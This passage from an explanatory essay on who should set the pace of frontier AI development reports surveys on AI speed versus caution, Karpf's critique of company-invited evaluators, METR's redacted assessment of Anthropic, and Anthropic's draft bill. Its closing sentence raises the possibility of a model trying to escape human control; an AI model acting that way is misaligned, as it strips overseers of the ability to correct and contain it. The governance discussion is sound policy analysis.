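The same survey asked what rate of AI progress over the next five years would make researchers most optimistic about humanity's future, assuming any change in speed affected all projects equally. About 35% chose slower progress, 27% the current speed and 38% faster progress. The survey predates the capabilities and incidents of 2026, and opinion may have changed a lot since.

The American public is much keener on caution. In spring 2025 Gallup asked 3,128 adults to choose between keeping rules for AI safety and data security, even if AI develops more slowly, and developing AI as fast as possible, even with fewer rules. Keeping the rules was the choice of 80%, and 9% chose speed. About four in five also thought it important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries, but Gallup didn't mention in the question about rules that the country might lose that lead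 by slowing down. Later in 2025 the Future of Life Institute polled 2,000 American adults, and 64% said that nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it. Only 5% favoured fast, unregulated development. The institute campaigns for a ban, so the Gallup result deserves more weight, but neither organisation asked people how many years of delay they would accept or what they would give up for it.

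### Who should set the pace?

Every delay a company has chosen for itself so far, including Anthropic's, can end whenever the company likes. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects to leaving the decision to the industry at all. He accepts that Amodei is sincere, but points out that Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic and that Amodei wasn't worried enough to postpone the company's stock market launch.

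Karpf's sharpest criticism is of embedded evaluators, whom Amodei compares to the supervisors who work inside banks. The government requires banks to accept supervisors and backs them with the threat of large fines, whereas a company that invites evaluators can also send them away. The evaluators would also work beside employees who may earn several times as much, so many will eventually apply for jobs at the company. Karpf expects them to end up more like Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that failed to stop the fraud at its client Enron.

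In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators disclose that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. OpenAI decided which dates the Hugging Face investigators could examine. Wijk and colleagues admit that concern about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future affected how they drafted and edited their report. They stand by their conclusions and took no payment, though they accepted roughly $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for the work.

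However, METR published its doubts about Anthropic's safety case. Anthropic could have vetoed the October review but removed nothing from it. Outsiders know more about both companies because of the evaluators.

In his November essay, Amodei answers part of Karpf's objection by calling for a law, but his company, Anthropic, is also helping to write it. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) discusses a leaked Anthropic draft bill that would have overridden a large part of state AI law, and doubts that it would have been better than no bill. The policy advocate Nathan Calvin complained that it also set an enormously high bar for the federal government to block a model. Amodei conceded that Anthropic could have handled the bill better, and listed sacrifices it had made for safety, such as supporting California's SB 53 and delaying Mythos.

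Governments have a better claim than AI companies to set the pace, since a catastrophe would harm people with no financial stake in those companies. But governments also have reasons to hurry, especially military ones, and fewer people who understand the models. A law could make evaluators as independent as bank supervisors by funding them through a levy on the whole industry, letting them publish without the company's permission, and allowing only the regulator to dismiss them. That would address most of what Karpf fears, but not the problem Cotra raises, because even a supervisor with every legal power needs a way to measure whether a model would try to escape human control.
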